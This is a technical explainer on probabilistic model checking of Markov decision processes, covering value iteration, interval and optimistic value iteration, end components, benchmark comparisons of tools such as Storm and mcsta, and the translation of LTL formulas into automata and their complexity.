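- **P_min = 0.** Start with S again, but add a state only if *every* one of its actions has a chance of entering the set. From any state that remains outside, some policy avoids S for ever.
- **P_min = 1.** Start with the states where P_min is above 0. Keep removing states outside S that have an action with a chance of leaving the set. From the states that remain, every policy reaches S with probability 1.
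- **P_max = 1.** Start with all states as candidates. Work backwards from S, adding a candidate if it has an action that might enter the set built so far and can't leave the candidates. Then drop every candidate that the search didn't add, and repeat until nothing changes.

The last search takes two rounds to establish that the robot can reach t with probability 1. In the first round, it adds s because dashing might lead to t, but it never adds d, so d is no longer a candidate. In the second round, dashing no longer qualifies because it might lead to d, but being careful still qualifies because it leads only to t or back to s. The search therefore keeps s, which establishes that P_max(F t) = 1 without any arithmetic.

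According to Forejt and colleagues, these searches reduce rounding errors and can speed up the rest of the computation. But in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (2026), Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues were surprised to find that the searches consistently slowed the model checker mcsta on some benchmarks.

### The Bellman equations

For the other states, the best probabilities satisfy a system of equations named after Richard Bellman. Let x(u) be P_max of reaching S from state u, and let P(v | u, a) be the probability that action a leads from u to v. Then

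x(u) = 1 if u is in S

x(u) = 0 if u has no route to S

x(u) = max over actions a of Σᵥ P(v | u, a) × x(v) otherwise

In words, the value of an action is the average value of the states it may lead to, and the value of a state is the value of its best action. For the robot in s, with x short for x(s), the equation is

x = max(0.9, 0.5 + 0.5x, x)

where the three terms stand for dashing, being careful and waiting. Its only solution between 0 and 1 is x = 1.

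The equations for P_min use "min" in place of "max" and set x(u) to 0 wherever the graph search found that P_min is 0. Without the search, the equations can have more than one solution. For the robot, every number from 0 to 0.9 satisfies x = min(0.9, 0.5 + 0.5x, x), but the search finds that P_min is 0.

### Why memory doesn't help

Some memoryless deterministic policy achieves P_max for Reach(S), and another achieves P_min. If the agent is in state u and hasn't yet reached S, its chance of reaching S depends on u and its future choices, but not on how it got to u. An action that is best after one history is therefore best after every other such history that ends in u. Choosing randomly between actions doesn't help either, since the result is an average of their values.

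An action can attain the maximum in the Bellman equation and still be a bad choice. For the robot, waiting and being careful both have the value x(s) = 1, but a robot that always waits never reaches t. To avoid this, the policy has to choose, among the actions that attain the maximum, one that might bring the agent closer to S.

Such an action always exists in a state with a positive value. Every inferior action lowers the probability of reaching S by at least some fixed amount, so if the agent could reach S only by taking one, every policy would fall short of P_max by a fixed margin, which contradicts the definition of P_max. An agent that always chooses actions of the required kind almost surely ends up either in S or in a state with value 0, by the block argument for Markov chains. Its choices also keep the expected value of x constant from step to step, so the value it started with equals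 its probability of ending in S. Forejt and colleagues' algorithm achieves the same effect by changing the action in a state only when the new one is strictly better.

A deadline changes this, because the best action may depend on how much time remains:

| Steps left | Dash now | Careful now, then the best choice | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 | 0.95 |
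| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975 | 0.975 |

The best policy for F≤k t is to be careful until one step remains and then dash. No memoryless policy can do this, because the agent needs a step counter. With two steps, always dashing reaches t with probability 0.9 and always being careful with probability 0.75. The best random mixture dashes with probability 7/8 in each step and reaches t with probability only about 0.903. If the designer builds the counter into the states, a memoryless policy is enough, but the MDP becomes about k times larger.

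The best policy under plain F t never risks the dead end, but under F≤k t it takes that risk on the last step and reaches the dead end with probability 0.1 × 0.5ᵏ⁻¹. A designer who adds a deadline to make an agent faster therefore also makes it take this risk, unless the specification limits the risk separately.

### Three ways to solve the equations

*Value iteration* starts with the value 1 for states in S and 0 for all others, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equations. After n rounds, each state's value is the best probability of reaching S within n steps. The last column of the table above therefore also gives the robot's values for the first three rounds. A fixed number of rounds gives the exact answer for a step-bounded property, but for Reach(S) itself the values may only approach the answer, as the robot's values 0.9, 0.95, 0.975, … approach 1.

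*Policy iteration* starts with any memoryless deterministic policy and calculates its values. In each state, it then switches to the action that looks best under those values, and it repeats both steps until no switch improves the values. Suppose the robot starts with "always wait", which has value 0. Dashing then looks best, with 0.9 against 0.5 for being careful. Under "always dash", s has value 0.9, so being careful once and then dashing has value 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and the robot switches again. "Always careful" has value 1, so the algorithm stops. The algorithm always terminates because there are finitely many memoryless deterministic policies and each round of switches produces a better one.

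*Linear programming* treats the values as unknowns in an optimisation problem. For P_max, each action adds the constraint that the state's value is at least the action's value, and the solver minimises the sum of all values. The robot's constraints are x ≥ 0.9, x ≥ 0.5 + 0.5x and x ≥ x, and the smallest x that satisfies them is 1.

With n states and m actions, a round of value iteration takes on the order of m × n² operations, or fewer if each action has few possible outcomes. A round of policy iteration takes on the order of m × n² + n³. *Reinforcement Learning*, an older survey, gives these figures for methods with discounted rewards, but they also hold without discounting. Discounting does affect the number of rounds. Hartmanns and colleagues point out that, without it, both methods can take exponential time in the worst case, whereas some linear programming algorithms always finish in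 polynomial time.

In practice, the ranking is nearly the reverse. Forejt and colleagues timed the methods on eight problems. Linear programming did not scale to models of that size. Policy iteration tried at most 52 policies, but it was never faster than the best version of value iteration. The number of states was a poor guide to the running time. Value iteration needed 345 rounds and 17 seconds for a network protocol with 1,870,338 states, but 70,681 rounds and 369 seconds for a consensus protocol with 166,016 states. The Gauss–Seidel variant, which uses each new value immediately within the same round, cut the consensus protocol's time to 190 seconds.

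### When value iteration stops too early

For years, the usual rule was to stop value iteration once no value changed by more than a small threshold. This rule can produce answers that are badly wrong.

Consider a system with no choices. In each step, it stays where it is with probability 0.999, moves to the target with probability 0.0005 and moves to a dead end with probability 0.0005. By symmetry, it reaches the target with probability 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0, and its first round gives 0.0005. If the threshold is 0.001, this change is small enough that the algorithm stops and returns 0.0005.

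A smaller threshold reduces the error, but no threshold is small enough for every system. In this system, the remaining error is always about 1,000 times the last change, so a threshold of one in a million leaves an error of about 0.001 after more than 6,000 rounds. In a system that converged more slowly, the error would be a larger multiple of the last change. Stopping when the change falls below 0.1% of the current value is better than the original rule, but it gives about 0.25.

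Value iteration that starts from 0 always underestimates the probability, which matters for safety. If the target were a crash, the early answer of 0.0005 would appear to satisfy P≤0.01[F crash], although the system crashes half the time.

Forejt and colleagues warned that the stopping test doesn't guarantee an accurate result. Haddad and Monmege later showed how large the errors can be, and *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) reports that the problem also affects practical benchmarks. At that time, PRISM and Storm, another leading model checker, both used value iteration by default.

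Policy iteration and linear programming are exact in theory, but ordinary computer arithmetic is inexact. Hartmanns and colleagues tested both methods on a deliberately difficult family of MDPs. The agent starts in the middle of a line and wins at one end and loses at the other. "Move" takes it one step outwards with probability 0.5 and otherwise back to the middle. "Jump" takes it to either end with equal probability. The best policy always moves, except in the state next to the losing end, where it jumps. It wins with probability 2/3, compared with 0.5 for jumping immediately.

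With 20 steps on each side, value iteration in Storm and mcsta returned 0.5 for P_max and 0.247 for P_min, whose true value is 1/3. Storm's policy iteration gave correct answers up to length 20, while the linear programming solvers that use ordinary arithmetic failed beyond lengths ranging from 18 to 34. For longer lines, these methods also mostly returned about 0.5.

Policy iteration can even magnify an error. In an example from Hartmanns and colleagues, the agent can take a quick gamble, which wins with probability 0.1, or a slow one, which nearly always returns it to the start but otherwise wins or loses with equal probability. Repeating the slow gamble wins with probability 0.5. But if the current policy is to take the quick gamble, trying the slow one once improves the agent's chances only slightly. A tiny error in evaluating the current policy can hide that improvement, and the algorithm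 then stops at 0.1.

### End components, or the value of waiting

One remedy for early stopping is to run a second iteration that approaches the answer from above. It starts with the value 1 in every state except those with no route to S. The computation stops when the upper and lower values are close enough, but the upper values may never come down.

Suppose the robot can no longer be careful. Its best chance of reaching t is now 0.9, by dashing, and its Bellman equation is

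x = max(0.9, x)

Every number from 0.9 to 1 solves this equation. The iteration from below reaches 0.9, the correct value, in its first round and stays there. The iteration from above starts at 1 and stays there, because waiting in a state with value 1 also has value 1. A robot that waits forever never arrives, but the equation doesn't capture this. The correct value of P_max is therefore the *least* solution of the Bellman equations.

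An *end component* is a part of an MDP where an agent can stay for ever in this way. It consists of a non-empty set of states T and a set of actions B, with at least one action for each state in T. No action in B leads out of T, and the agent can travel from any state in T to any other using only actions in B. *Of Cores* (2019) describes it as a set of states for which some strategy keeps every possible path inside. An end component is *maximal* if it isn't part of a larger one. In the robot's MDP, the state s with the action "wait" forms an end component, and so do t and d on their own.

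*Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024) identifies end components as the reason value iteration from above can converge to a wrong limit. They don't always cause this error. The original robot can wait too, but its upper value of 1 happens to be correct because it can also be careful.

Deleting actions that leave the agent where it is would fix the robot but not the general problem. Suppose an agent can walk back and forth between two rooms, a and b. From room a it can take an exit that leads to the target with probability 0.9, and from room b one that leads there with probability 0.6. If it fails, it ends up in a dead end. The equations are

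x(a) = max(0.9, x(b))

x(b) = max(0.6, x(a))

Setting both values to 1 solves these equations, because each room's value appears to justify the other's.

Collapsing each maximal end component into a single state fixes this. The new state keeps the actions that might leave the component and drops those that stay inside. For the two rooms, the equation becomes x = max(0.9, 0.6), which has the single solution 0.9. An agent inside an end component can reach any of its states with probability 1 and then take the best exit, so all the states have the same value and collapsing them doesn't change P_max. A component with no exit and no target becomes a dead end with value 0.

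The repair is simpler for P_min. A policy that minimises the chance of reaching the target can stay in an end component, so every end component without a target has P_min equal to 0 and becomes part of the dead end. For the robot, this gives the correct value in s, P_min(F t) = 0.

After either repair, every policy almost surely ends in the target or in a dead end. The Bellman equations then have only one solution, and the iterations from above and below both approach it.

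### Methods with error bounds

Haddad and Monmege combined these ideas in *interval iteration*, which collapses the end components and then iterates from below and above. The true value always lies between the two results, so their gap bounds the error. Bounding the value from above wasn't entirely new, and *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) also cites work from 2005 and 2014 for it.

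Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) used a proof assistant to prove an explicit limit on how long interval iteration takes, in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*. Let η be the smallest positive transition probability, and let I be the number of steps within which every policy has a chance of at least ηᴵ of reaching the target or a dead end. After i × I rounds, the gap between the upper and lower bounds is at most (1 − ηᴵ)ⁱ.

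For the slow system, η is 0.0005 and I is 1, so this formula guarantees a gap below 0.001 after 13,813 rounds. The actual gap after n rounds is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 0.001 after 6,905 rounds. That is still a lot of computation for a system with one undecided state, and the later methods are designed to reduce it.

*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) presents a method that doesn't need to start from an upper bound. After k rounds, the method has computed the probability p of reaching the target within k steps and the probability q that the outcome is still undecided after k steps. If every undecided state has a true value between l and u, the value of the starting state lies between p + q × l and p + q × u. The method also obtains l and u from p and q. In the slow system there is only one undecided state, so its value satisfies x = p + qx, which gives x = p/(1 − q). After one round, p is 0.0005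 and q is 0.999, so x is exactly 0.5. With many undecided states, p/(1 − q) differs between them, and in a Markov chain its smallest and largest values serve as l and u. In an MDP, the method also has to account for the policy's choices.

*Optimistic value iteration* runs ordinary value iteration, guesses upper bounds slightly above the result and then tests them. If another round of updates raises none of the guesses, they are upper bounds. In the slow system, suppose the guess is 0.0015, just above the false answer of 0.0005. The update gives 0.0005 + 0.999 × 0.0015, or about 0.002, which is higher, so the guess fails and the algorithm continues. A guess of 0.501 passes, since the update lowers it to 0.500999.

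*Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) relies more heavily on guesses. Its algorithm guesses a state's value, checks the guess, and uses the result to tighten the lower or upper bound. When only one state is undecided, every guess at least halves the interval. In the slow system, a guess of 0.25 rises to 0.25025 after an update, so the true value is higher, and a guess of 0.75 falls to 0.74975, so the true value is lower. Ten guesses narrow the interval from 1 to less than 0.001. Larger models take more work because the algorithm has to call itself on smaller problems to check a guess.

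A list of upper bounds that passes this test is also a *certificate*. Anyone can check it with one round of updates, however long the original computation took, without having to trust the program that produced it. Lower bounds are harder to certify because a value can solve the equation and still be too high. For the robot that can't be careful, 0.95 also solves x = max(0.9, x), but the true value is 0.9. A certificate for a lower bound needs additional evidence, such as a policy that attains it and a check that this policy keeps making progress towards S instead of waiting.

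### Rounding errors and machine-checked proofs

All these guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but model checkers mostly use floating-point numbers, which store many fractions, including 0.1, with a small error. Exact fractions would avoid the problem, but they make the computation much slower. Kohlen and colleagues instead round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The interval may then be slightly too wide, but it always contains the true value.

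A correct method can also fail because of a mistake in its published description or in the code that implements it. Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has a subtle omission that causes problems on only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set. They also report that mcsta's code for interval iteration with expected rewards never converges for some inputs.

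Kohlen and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify interval iteration for reachability, from the mathematical definition to low-level code. They describe the result as the first correct-by-construction implementation of a probabilistic model checking algorithm. They built it into mcsta and found its speed competitive with that of leading tools.

The proof for the code shows that the true value lies between the two bounds whenever the program stops, but not that the bounds get close together. They do with exact arithmetic, but rounding outwards can keep them apart, so the program also limits the number of iterations. This suits a safety requirement, because if the program fails to bring the bounds together, the user sees a wide interval instead of a precise but wrong number.

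### What the tools can handle

Hartmanns and colleagues compared the methods on 80 problems, 35 about reachability and 45 about expected rewards. They chose problems that at least one method solved within two minutes and at least one method took more than five seconds to solve. In the main comparison, each run had 15 minutes, four processor cores and 16 GB of memory. They counted an answer as wrong if it differed by more than 0.1% from a reference value, which they had for 71 of the problems.

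| Method | Tool | Correct | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, ordinary stopping rule | Storm | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Value iteration, ordinary stopping rule | mcsta | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| Interval iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Optimistic value iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Linear programming with Gurobi, a commercial solver | Storm | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Value iteration with exact fractions | Storm | 25 | 0 | 55 |
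| Linear programming with exact fractions (SoPlex) | Storm | 10 | 0 | 70 |

Ordinary value iteration was the fastest method, but about one in sixteen of the answers Storm computed with it was wrong. The two methods with error bounds solved more problems correctly, so there is little reason to use a method without them. Linear programming did much worse, despite its better worst-case complexity.

The guarantees still depend on correct code. In mcsta, optimistic value iteration gave 2 wrong answers, sound value iteration gave 13 and interval iteration gave 12. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute these errors at least partly to bugs in mcsta's code for collapsing end components. Such bugs are a good reason for the kind of verification that Kohlen and colleagues carried out.

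The ranking also depends on the models. On a separate set of 200 problems from a runtime-monitoring application, value iteration was often wrong, and policy iteration and linear programming did clearly better. Many transitions in those models lead back to the initial state, as in the deliberately difficult line. The overall recommendation is to use value iteration, preferably the optimistic version, unless the model has features that favour another method.

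These tools can handle MDPs with one or two million states on ordinary computers. Forejt and colleagues timed models with up to 1.87 million states on a machine with 8 GB of memory, and Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, worked with a network protocol that has 1.5 million states. However, each new feature of the world multiplies the number of states. An MDP for a robot on a grid of 100 cells with 14 doors, each open or shut, already has 100 × 2¹⁴ states, or about 1.6 million. Some methods therefore explore only part of the MDP. The method in *Of Cores*, for example, looks for a set of states that runs leave with only a small probability ε, so ignoring the other states changes the answer by at most ε.

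Besides the probability, a model checker can return a policy that achieves it, normally as a table with an action for each state. A table with 1.5 million rows is too long for a designer to read. Andriushchenko and colleagues look for decision trees, which choose an action through a short series of tests on the state. For their largest protocol, they found a tree with 22 tests that lost less than 1% of the performance, while an existing tool had produced one with 236.

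## Checking any LTL formula by turning it into reachability (1988–2026)

The methods for Reach(S) work because an agent's chance of reaching S depends only on its current state and what it does next. For most other LTL formulas, the chance of satisfying the formula also depends on where the agent has already been. The standard solution adds the relevant history to the states, which turns checking the formula into a Reach(S) problem on a larger MDP.

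### A task that needs memory

Suppose an agent starts in a hub next to two rooms, a and b. Its only choice there is which room to set out for. With probability 0.9 it reaches the room and then returns to the hub; otherwise it falls into a dead end and stays there. Its task is to visit both rooms in either order, written F a ∧ F b.

Under a memoryless deterministic policy, the agent sets out for the same room every time, so it completes the task with probability 0.

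Tossing a fair coin in the hub is better. The first trip takes the agent to one of the rooms with probability 0.9. Each later trip takes it to the other room with probability 0.45, back to the room it has already visited with probability 0.45, and to the dead end with probability 0.1. It therefore reaches the other room with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.1) = 9/11, and completes the task with probability 0.9 × 9/11, or about 0.736, which is higher than with any biased coin.

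An agent that remembers where it has been can go to a first and then to b, which succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. No policy can do better, because the task takes at least two trips. Flipping a coin does worse because the agent sometimes makes a risky trip to a room it has already visited. Randomness can replace memory here only if the trips are safe, in which case flipping a coin succeeds with probability 1.

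### From the formula to an automaton

An automaton reads the labels of a run one state at a time and tracks progress on the formula. It is deterministic if its current state and the next label always determine its next state. Four states are enough for F a ∧ F b, and each can be named after what the agent still has to do: "F a ∧ F b", "F b", "F a" and "true". Reading the label a takes the automaton from the first state to "F b", and reading b then takes it to "true".

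Many translation programs build automata that use formulas as states. A program can construct these states as it needs them, so it never has to build those that the MDP can't reach. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (Lidell and Piterman, 2026) extends the method to LTL with past operators.

For some formulas, such as G F a, the rest of the run must satisfy the same formula whatever labels have appeared so far. The automaton therefore also needs an acceptance condition on the states it visits infinitely often. For G F a, two states are enough, "yes" if the latest label was a and "no" otherwise. A run satisfies the formula if the automaton visits "yes" infinitely often. This is a Büchi condition, which requires infinitely many visits to a chosen set of accepting states.

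A deterministic automaton with a Büchi condition can't express every LTL formula. For example, it can't express F G a, which means that a is always true from some point on. If such an automaton existed, we could feed it a's until it visited an accepting state, then one label other than a, then a's until it visited an accepting state again, and so on. It would reach an accepting state each time, because a run that continued with a's forever would satisfy F G a and so would have to be accepted. The whole run would then visit accepting states infinitely often, so the automaton would accept it even though a is false infinitely often.

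A Rabin condition solves this problem. *Probabilistic Model Checking via Families of Deterministic and Unambiguous Finite Automata* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Spork, 2026) defines it as a set of pairs (T, R), where T and R are sets of states. The automaton accepts if, for at least one pair, it visits T only finitely often and R infinitely often. For F G a, the same "yes" and "no" states work with T = {no} and R = {yes}. Every LTL formula has a deterministic Rabin automaton.

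### The product

The next step combines the MDP and the automaton into a product. Each state of the product is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the MDP and q is a state of the automaton. If an action leads from s to s′ with probability p, it leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the same probability, where q′ is the state the automaton moves to from q when it reads the label of s′. In the initial state of the product, the automaton has already read the label of the MDP's initial state.

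The hub example has four MDP states and four automaton states, but only 12 of the 16 pairs are reachable. The hub now appears four times:

| Still to do | Best choice in the hub | Best probability |
|---|---|---|
| F a ∧ F b | either room | 0.81 |
| F b | room b | 0.9 |
| F a | room a | 0.9 |
| nothing | either room | 1 |

Each run of the MDP corresponds to exactly one run of the product, and the two runs have the same probability under corresponding policies. But a memoryless policy on the product can choose different rooms in different copies of the hub. To follow this policy in the original MDP, the agent updates the automaton as it goes and uses the automaton's state as its memory.

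The number of automaton states is therefore an upper limit on the memory the agent needs, though it may need less. In the hub, one bit is enough to record whether the agent has already visited room a. For Reach(S), the automaton has two states, "not yet" and "reached". The agent needs no memory because its choices no longer matter after the automaton enters "reached".

### Accepting end components

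Under any policy, the states and actions that a run of the product repeats infinitely often almost surely form an end component. Whether the run satisfies the formula depends only on this end component. An end component is *accepting* if, for at least one Rabin pair, it contains no state from T and at least one from R. An agent inside it can satisfy the formula with probability 1 by visiting all its states again and again. If U is the set of all states in accepting end components, then

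P_max(φ) = P_max(F U)

where the left side refers to the original MDP and the right side to the product. The right side is an ordinary Reach(S) problem. For P_min(φ), a program can build the automaton for ¬φ instead and subtract the result from 1.

In the hub example, the only accepting end component is the dead end entered after the agent has visited both rooms. The agent can't stop making trips, so it eventually falls into the dead end, but falling in after completing the task does no harm because F a ∧ F b is already true. The maximum probability of reaching this component is 0.81. If the task were G F a, there would be no accepting end component and P_max would be 0, because the agent would eventually fall into the dead end and stop visiting room a.

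Checking only the maximal end components would miss some accepting ones. Suppose an agent can walk between two rooms, a and b, or stay where it is, and its task is F G a. The maximal end component contains a "no" state because it includes both rooms, but the agent can satisfy the formula by staying in a forever. To find the accepting components inside larger ones, a program takes each Rabin pair, removes the states in T and all actions that might lead to them, and looks for end components in what remains.

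### Why the automaton must not guess

A *nondeterministic* automaton may have several possible next states for the same label. It accepts a run if at least one sequence of choices leads to acceptance. These choices are usually called guesses because the right one often depends on later labels. Nondeterministic automata are easier to build than deterministic ones. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) describes making them deterministic as notoriously difficult in both theory and practice.

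Using a nondeterministic automaton in the product can give the wrong probability. Suppose the next step of a run is a fair coin toss, and the formula is X heads ∨ X tails, which is certain to be true. A nondeterministic automaton could guess the result before the toss and accept if the guess is correct. One of the two guesses is correct for every run, so the automaton accepts every run. But in the product, the policy has to choose the guess before the toss, so the best policy is correct with probability 0.5, although the formula has probability 1.

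Errors of this kind always make P_max too low, because a run satisfies the formula whenever the guesses succeed. The underestimate is conservative if the formula describes a goal, but dangerous if it describes an accident.

For a Markov chain, one solution is to add up the probabilities that each guess succeeds, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the coin. This works if the automaton is *unambiguous*, meaning that no run has more than one successful sequence of guesses. But adding the maximum probabilities can fail for an MDP, because the agent could act differently for each guess. In the hub, the guess "a" succeeds with probability 0.9 if the agent sets out for a, and the guess "b" succeeds with probability 0.9 if it sets out for b. These add up to 1.8, but the maximum probability of X a ∨ X b is 0.9.

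### Guesses that can wait

Some guesses are harmless because the agent can delay them until chance can no longer make them wrong. For F G a, an automaton can guess at any point that a will be true from then on. After the guess, it is deterministic and rejects the run if a is ever false. In the product, the guess becomes an extra action, which the agent can put off until it has reached an end component where it can keep a true forever.

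This automaton is *limit-deterministic*, which means that it is deterministic once it has visited an accepting state. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis showed how to turn any nondeterministic Büchi automaton into a limit-deterministic one, and Safra independently found essentially the same construction in 1988. In the deterministic part of the new automaton, each state is a pair of sets, P and Q. Q contains every state the old automaton could be in, and P contains those it could have reached by passing through an accepting state since P was last reset. The pair is accepting when P equals Q, and P is then reset. Since P is always a subset of Q, an automaton with n states gives at most 3ⁿ pairs.

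Limit-determinism isn't enough to compute exact probabilities. The coin automaton is limit-deterministic too, since it guesses only once, but it gives 0.5 instead of 1. It correctly shows that the probability is above 0, which was all Courcoubetis and Yannakakis needed. To check that every policy satisfies φ with probability 1, they tested whether some policy satisfies ¬φ with probability above 0.

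Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, call an automaton *good for MDPs* if its product with every finite MDP gives the correct P_max. All deterministic automata meet this condition, and so does the nondeterministic automaton for F G a above, but the coin automaton doesn't. They also construct good-for-MDPs automata that are not limit-deterministic, and show that these can be considerably better for reinforcement learning.

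The main practical advantage of these automata is that a program doesn't have to make them fully deterministic. They can also use a Büchi condition for any LTL formula, so an end component is accepting if it contains at least one accepting state, and the program doesn't have to search separately for each Rabin pair.

### Markov chains: removing one operator at a time

For Markov chains, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis found a method that needs no automaton. It picks a subformula with an innermost temporal operator, calculates the probability that the subformula is true from each state, and splits each state where that probability is strictly between 0 and 1 into two copies. The subformula is true for runs from one copy and false for runs from the other. A new label marks the states where the subformula is true and replaces it in the formula.

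In the earlier chain with states s, a, b and a dead end, F(a ∧ F b) had probability 0.51. Its innermost temporal formula is F b, which has probability 0.72 in s, 0.6 in a, 1 in b and 0 in the dead end. The method splits s and a into "true" and "false" copies because F b has a probability strictly between 0 and 1 in those states. The agent starts in the "true" copy of s with probability 0.72 and in the "false" copy with probability 0.28. It always goes from the "true" copy of a to b, and from the "false" copy of a to the dead end.

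The formula is now a reachability property with the "true" copy of a as its target. The agent reaches this target with probability 0.51, as before. Unlike a nested PCTL bound, the split separates successful visits to a from unsuccessful ones.

Each removal at most doubles the chain, so for a formula with k temporal operators, the final chain is at most 2ᵏ times the original size. Computing the exact probability therefore takes time exponential in the length of the formula but only polynomial in the size of the original chain. Deciding whether the probability is 1 takes only polynomial space, because a program can recompute parts of the enlarged chain instead of storing it. This decision problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial space. Checking LTL on a system without probabilities is also PSPACE-complete, so by this measure adding probabilities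 makes the problem no harder.

*Linear-Time Model Checking Branching Processes* (2021) notes that unambiguous automata lead to the same result. Baier and colleagues are looking for still smaller automata by using *families* of finite automata, in which one automaton reads the beginning of a run and others check the part that repeats forever. The translation from LTL can still be doubly exponential if these automata must be deterministic, but is only singly exponential if they may be unambiguous. In the unambiguous case, the polynomial-time algorithm still requires the first automaton to be deterministic.

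These methods don't carry over directly to MDPs, because the probability that b will follow a depends on what the agent does later. There is therefore no single number, like the chain's 0.6, to use when splitting a.

### Where the two exponentials come from

For MDPs, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis gave an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the MDP's size but doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. They published their first results in 1988 and a full version in 1995. The best earlier algorithm for full LTL was triply exponential.

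The first exponential comes from translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which has to track which parts of the formula are true. The second comes from making that automaton deterministic, because the deterministic version has to track the set of states the nondeterministic one could be in.

For example, suppose each room has a code made up of n yes-or-no labels, p₁ to pₙ. Every run passes exactly one checkpoint, which also shows a code. The agent must have visited a room with the same code before it gets there:

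F(¬check ∧ ⋀ᵢ ((pᵢ ∧ F(check ∧ pᵢ)) ∨ (¬pᵢ ∧ F(check ∧ ¬pᵢ))))

The symbol ⋀ᵢ joins the conditions for all n labels with "and", so the formula's length is proportional to n. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which room will match and store its code, which takes about 2ⁿ states. A deterministic automaton has to store every code the agent has seen so far, because any of them might appear at the checkpoint. There are 2ⁿ possible codes, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of them. Five labels give 32 codes and about 4.3 billion sets.

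No algorithm can avoid doubly exponential time in the worst case. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved this by encoding a two-player game played by a Turing machine with a tape of 2ⁿ cells. The policy chooses one player's moves, and the other player's moves are random. After each move, the policy also has to write out the tape, and it is tested on the contents of a randomly chosen cell. The MDP and the formula that checks the answers both have a size proportional to n. If the policy's player has a winning strategy, a policy that follows it and reports the tape correctly satisfies the formula on every run. Otherwise, every policy has a positive chance of failing in each round, and since the formula requires infinitely many rounds, the policy satisfies it with probability 0.

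### Cheaper kinds of formula

The worst-case complexity depends on which operators the formula contains and which question the designer asks. In *Complexity of Model Checking MDPs against LTL Specifications*, Kini and Viswanathan (2017) distinguish between asking whether some policy satisfies the formula with at least a given probability θ > 0 and asking whether some policy satisfies it with any nonzero probability.

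The table lists the operators that may appear anywhere in the formula. In every row, the designer may also combine whole formulas of that kind with "and", "or" and "not".

| Operators | Probability at least θ? | Probability above 0? |
|---|---|---|
| F, and | PSPACE | NP |
| F, and, or | EXPSPACE | NP |
| F, G, and, or | 2EXPTIME | NP |
| F, X, and | EXPTIME | EXPTIME |
| F, X, and, or | EXPSPACE | EXPTIME |
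| F, G, X, and, or | 2EXPTIME | EXPTIME |

Each entry is the class of problems for which the question is complete. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a program can check quickly. The classes grow in the order NP, PSPACE (polynomial space), EXPTIME (exponential time), EXPSPACE (exponential space) and 2EXPTIME (doubly exponential time).

The hub task belongs in the first row. So does the earlier task of delivering coffee without touching a decoration, F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration, because G ¬decoration is the negation of F decoration. The checkpoint formula belongs in the second row because it needs "or" inside F.

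The same lower bounds hold for the first question when θ is 1, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain its difficulty. The second question is often easier because a wrong guess matters less. An automaton that has to guess the result of a coin toss loses half the probability, but what remains is still above 0.

In *Optimal Translation of LTL to Limit Deterministic Automata*, Kini and Viswanathan use this to build smaller automata. For each subformula G ψ, the automaton guesses whether it is true now, will become true later, or will never be true. Once G ψ is true it stays true, so the guess changes at most once, from "later" to "now". A similar rule works for F ψ. With k such subformulas, there are at most 3ᵏ combinations of guesses, which is only singly exponential in k.

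This rule doesn't work for U because an until formula can alternate between true and false forever. The automaton can still be singly exponential if no U appears inside a G, and also for a somewhat larger fragment. But these smaller automata only make the second question faster to answer. For exact probabilities, the table still lists doubly exponential time for formulas with F, G, "and" and "or".

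### How recent translations work

According to Weinhuber and colleagues, the best current tools for LTL synthesis first rewrite the formula as a combination of simpler formulas, none of which switches more than once between operators such as F and operators such as G. Each part has a fairly simple deterministic automaton, and the tool runs all of them side by side. This avoids the traditional step of converting a nondeterministic automaton into a deterministic one.

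The rewriting can make the formula exponentially longer, which might seem to add a third exponential. It doesn't. If there are 2ⁿ parts and each automaton has 2^(2ⁿ) states, the combined automaton has at most

(2^(2ⁿ))^(2ⁿ) = 2^(2ⁿ × 2ⁿ) = 2^(2²ⁿ)

states, which is still doubly exponential.

Weinhuber and colleagues then translate these parts into LTLf+, a logic that applies LTL formulas to the finite beginnings of a run. F dock means that some beginning contains a visit to the dock, and G ¬stairs means that no beginning contains a visit to the stairs. For G F base, infinitely many beginnings must end at the base, and for F G base, all but finitely many must. This lets a program use ordinary automata on finite sequences, which it can efficiently reduce to their smallest possible size. Ordinary automata on infinite runs have no equally convenient smallest form. The worst case remains doubly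 exponential.

Finding the best translation in practice takes experiments, because worst-case results can't settle it. Kini and Viswanathan implemented their translation in a tool, Büchifier, which produced smaller automata than leading alternatives in most of their tests. For a single formula, a designer can look at the automaton itself. *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot* (2026) describes a browser tool that translates an LTL formula into automata with various acceptance conditions and identifies the simplest class it belongs to.

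### What short formulas cost

Most specifications for agents are far from the worst case. These deterministic automata are small enough to work out by hand, using states rather than transitions to record acceptance:

| Formula | Meaning | States |
|---|---|---|
| F dock | reach the dock | 2 |
| G ¬stairs | avoid the stairs | 2 |
| (¬office) U kitchen | kitchen before office | 3 |
| G(request → F response) | respond to every request | 2 |
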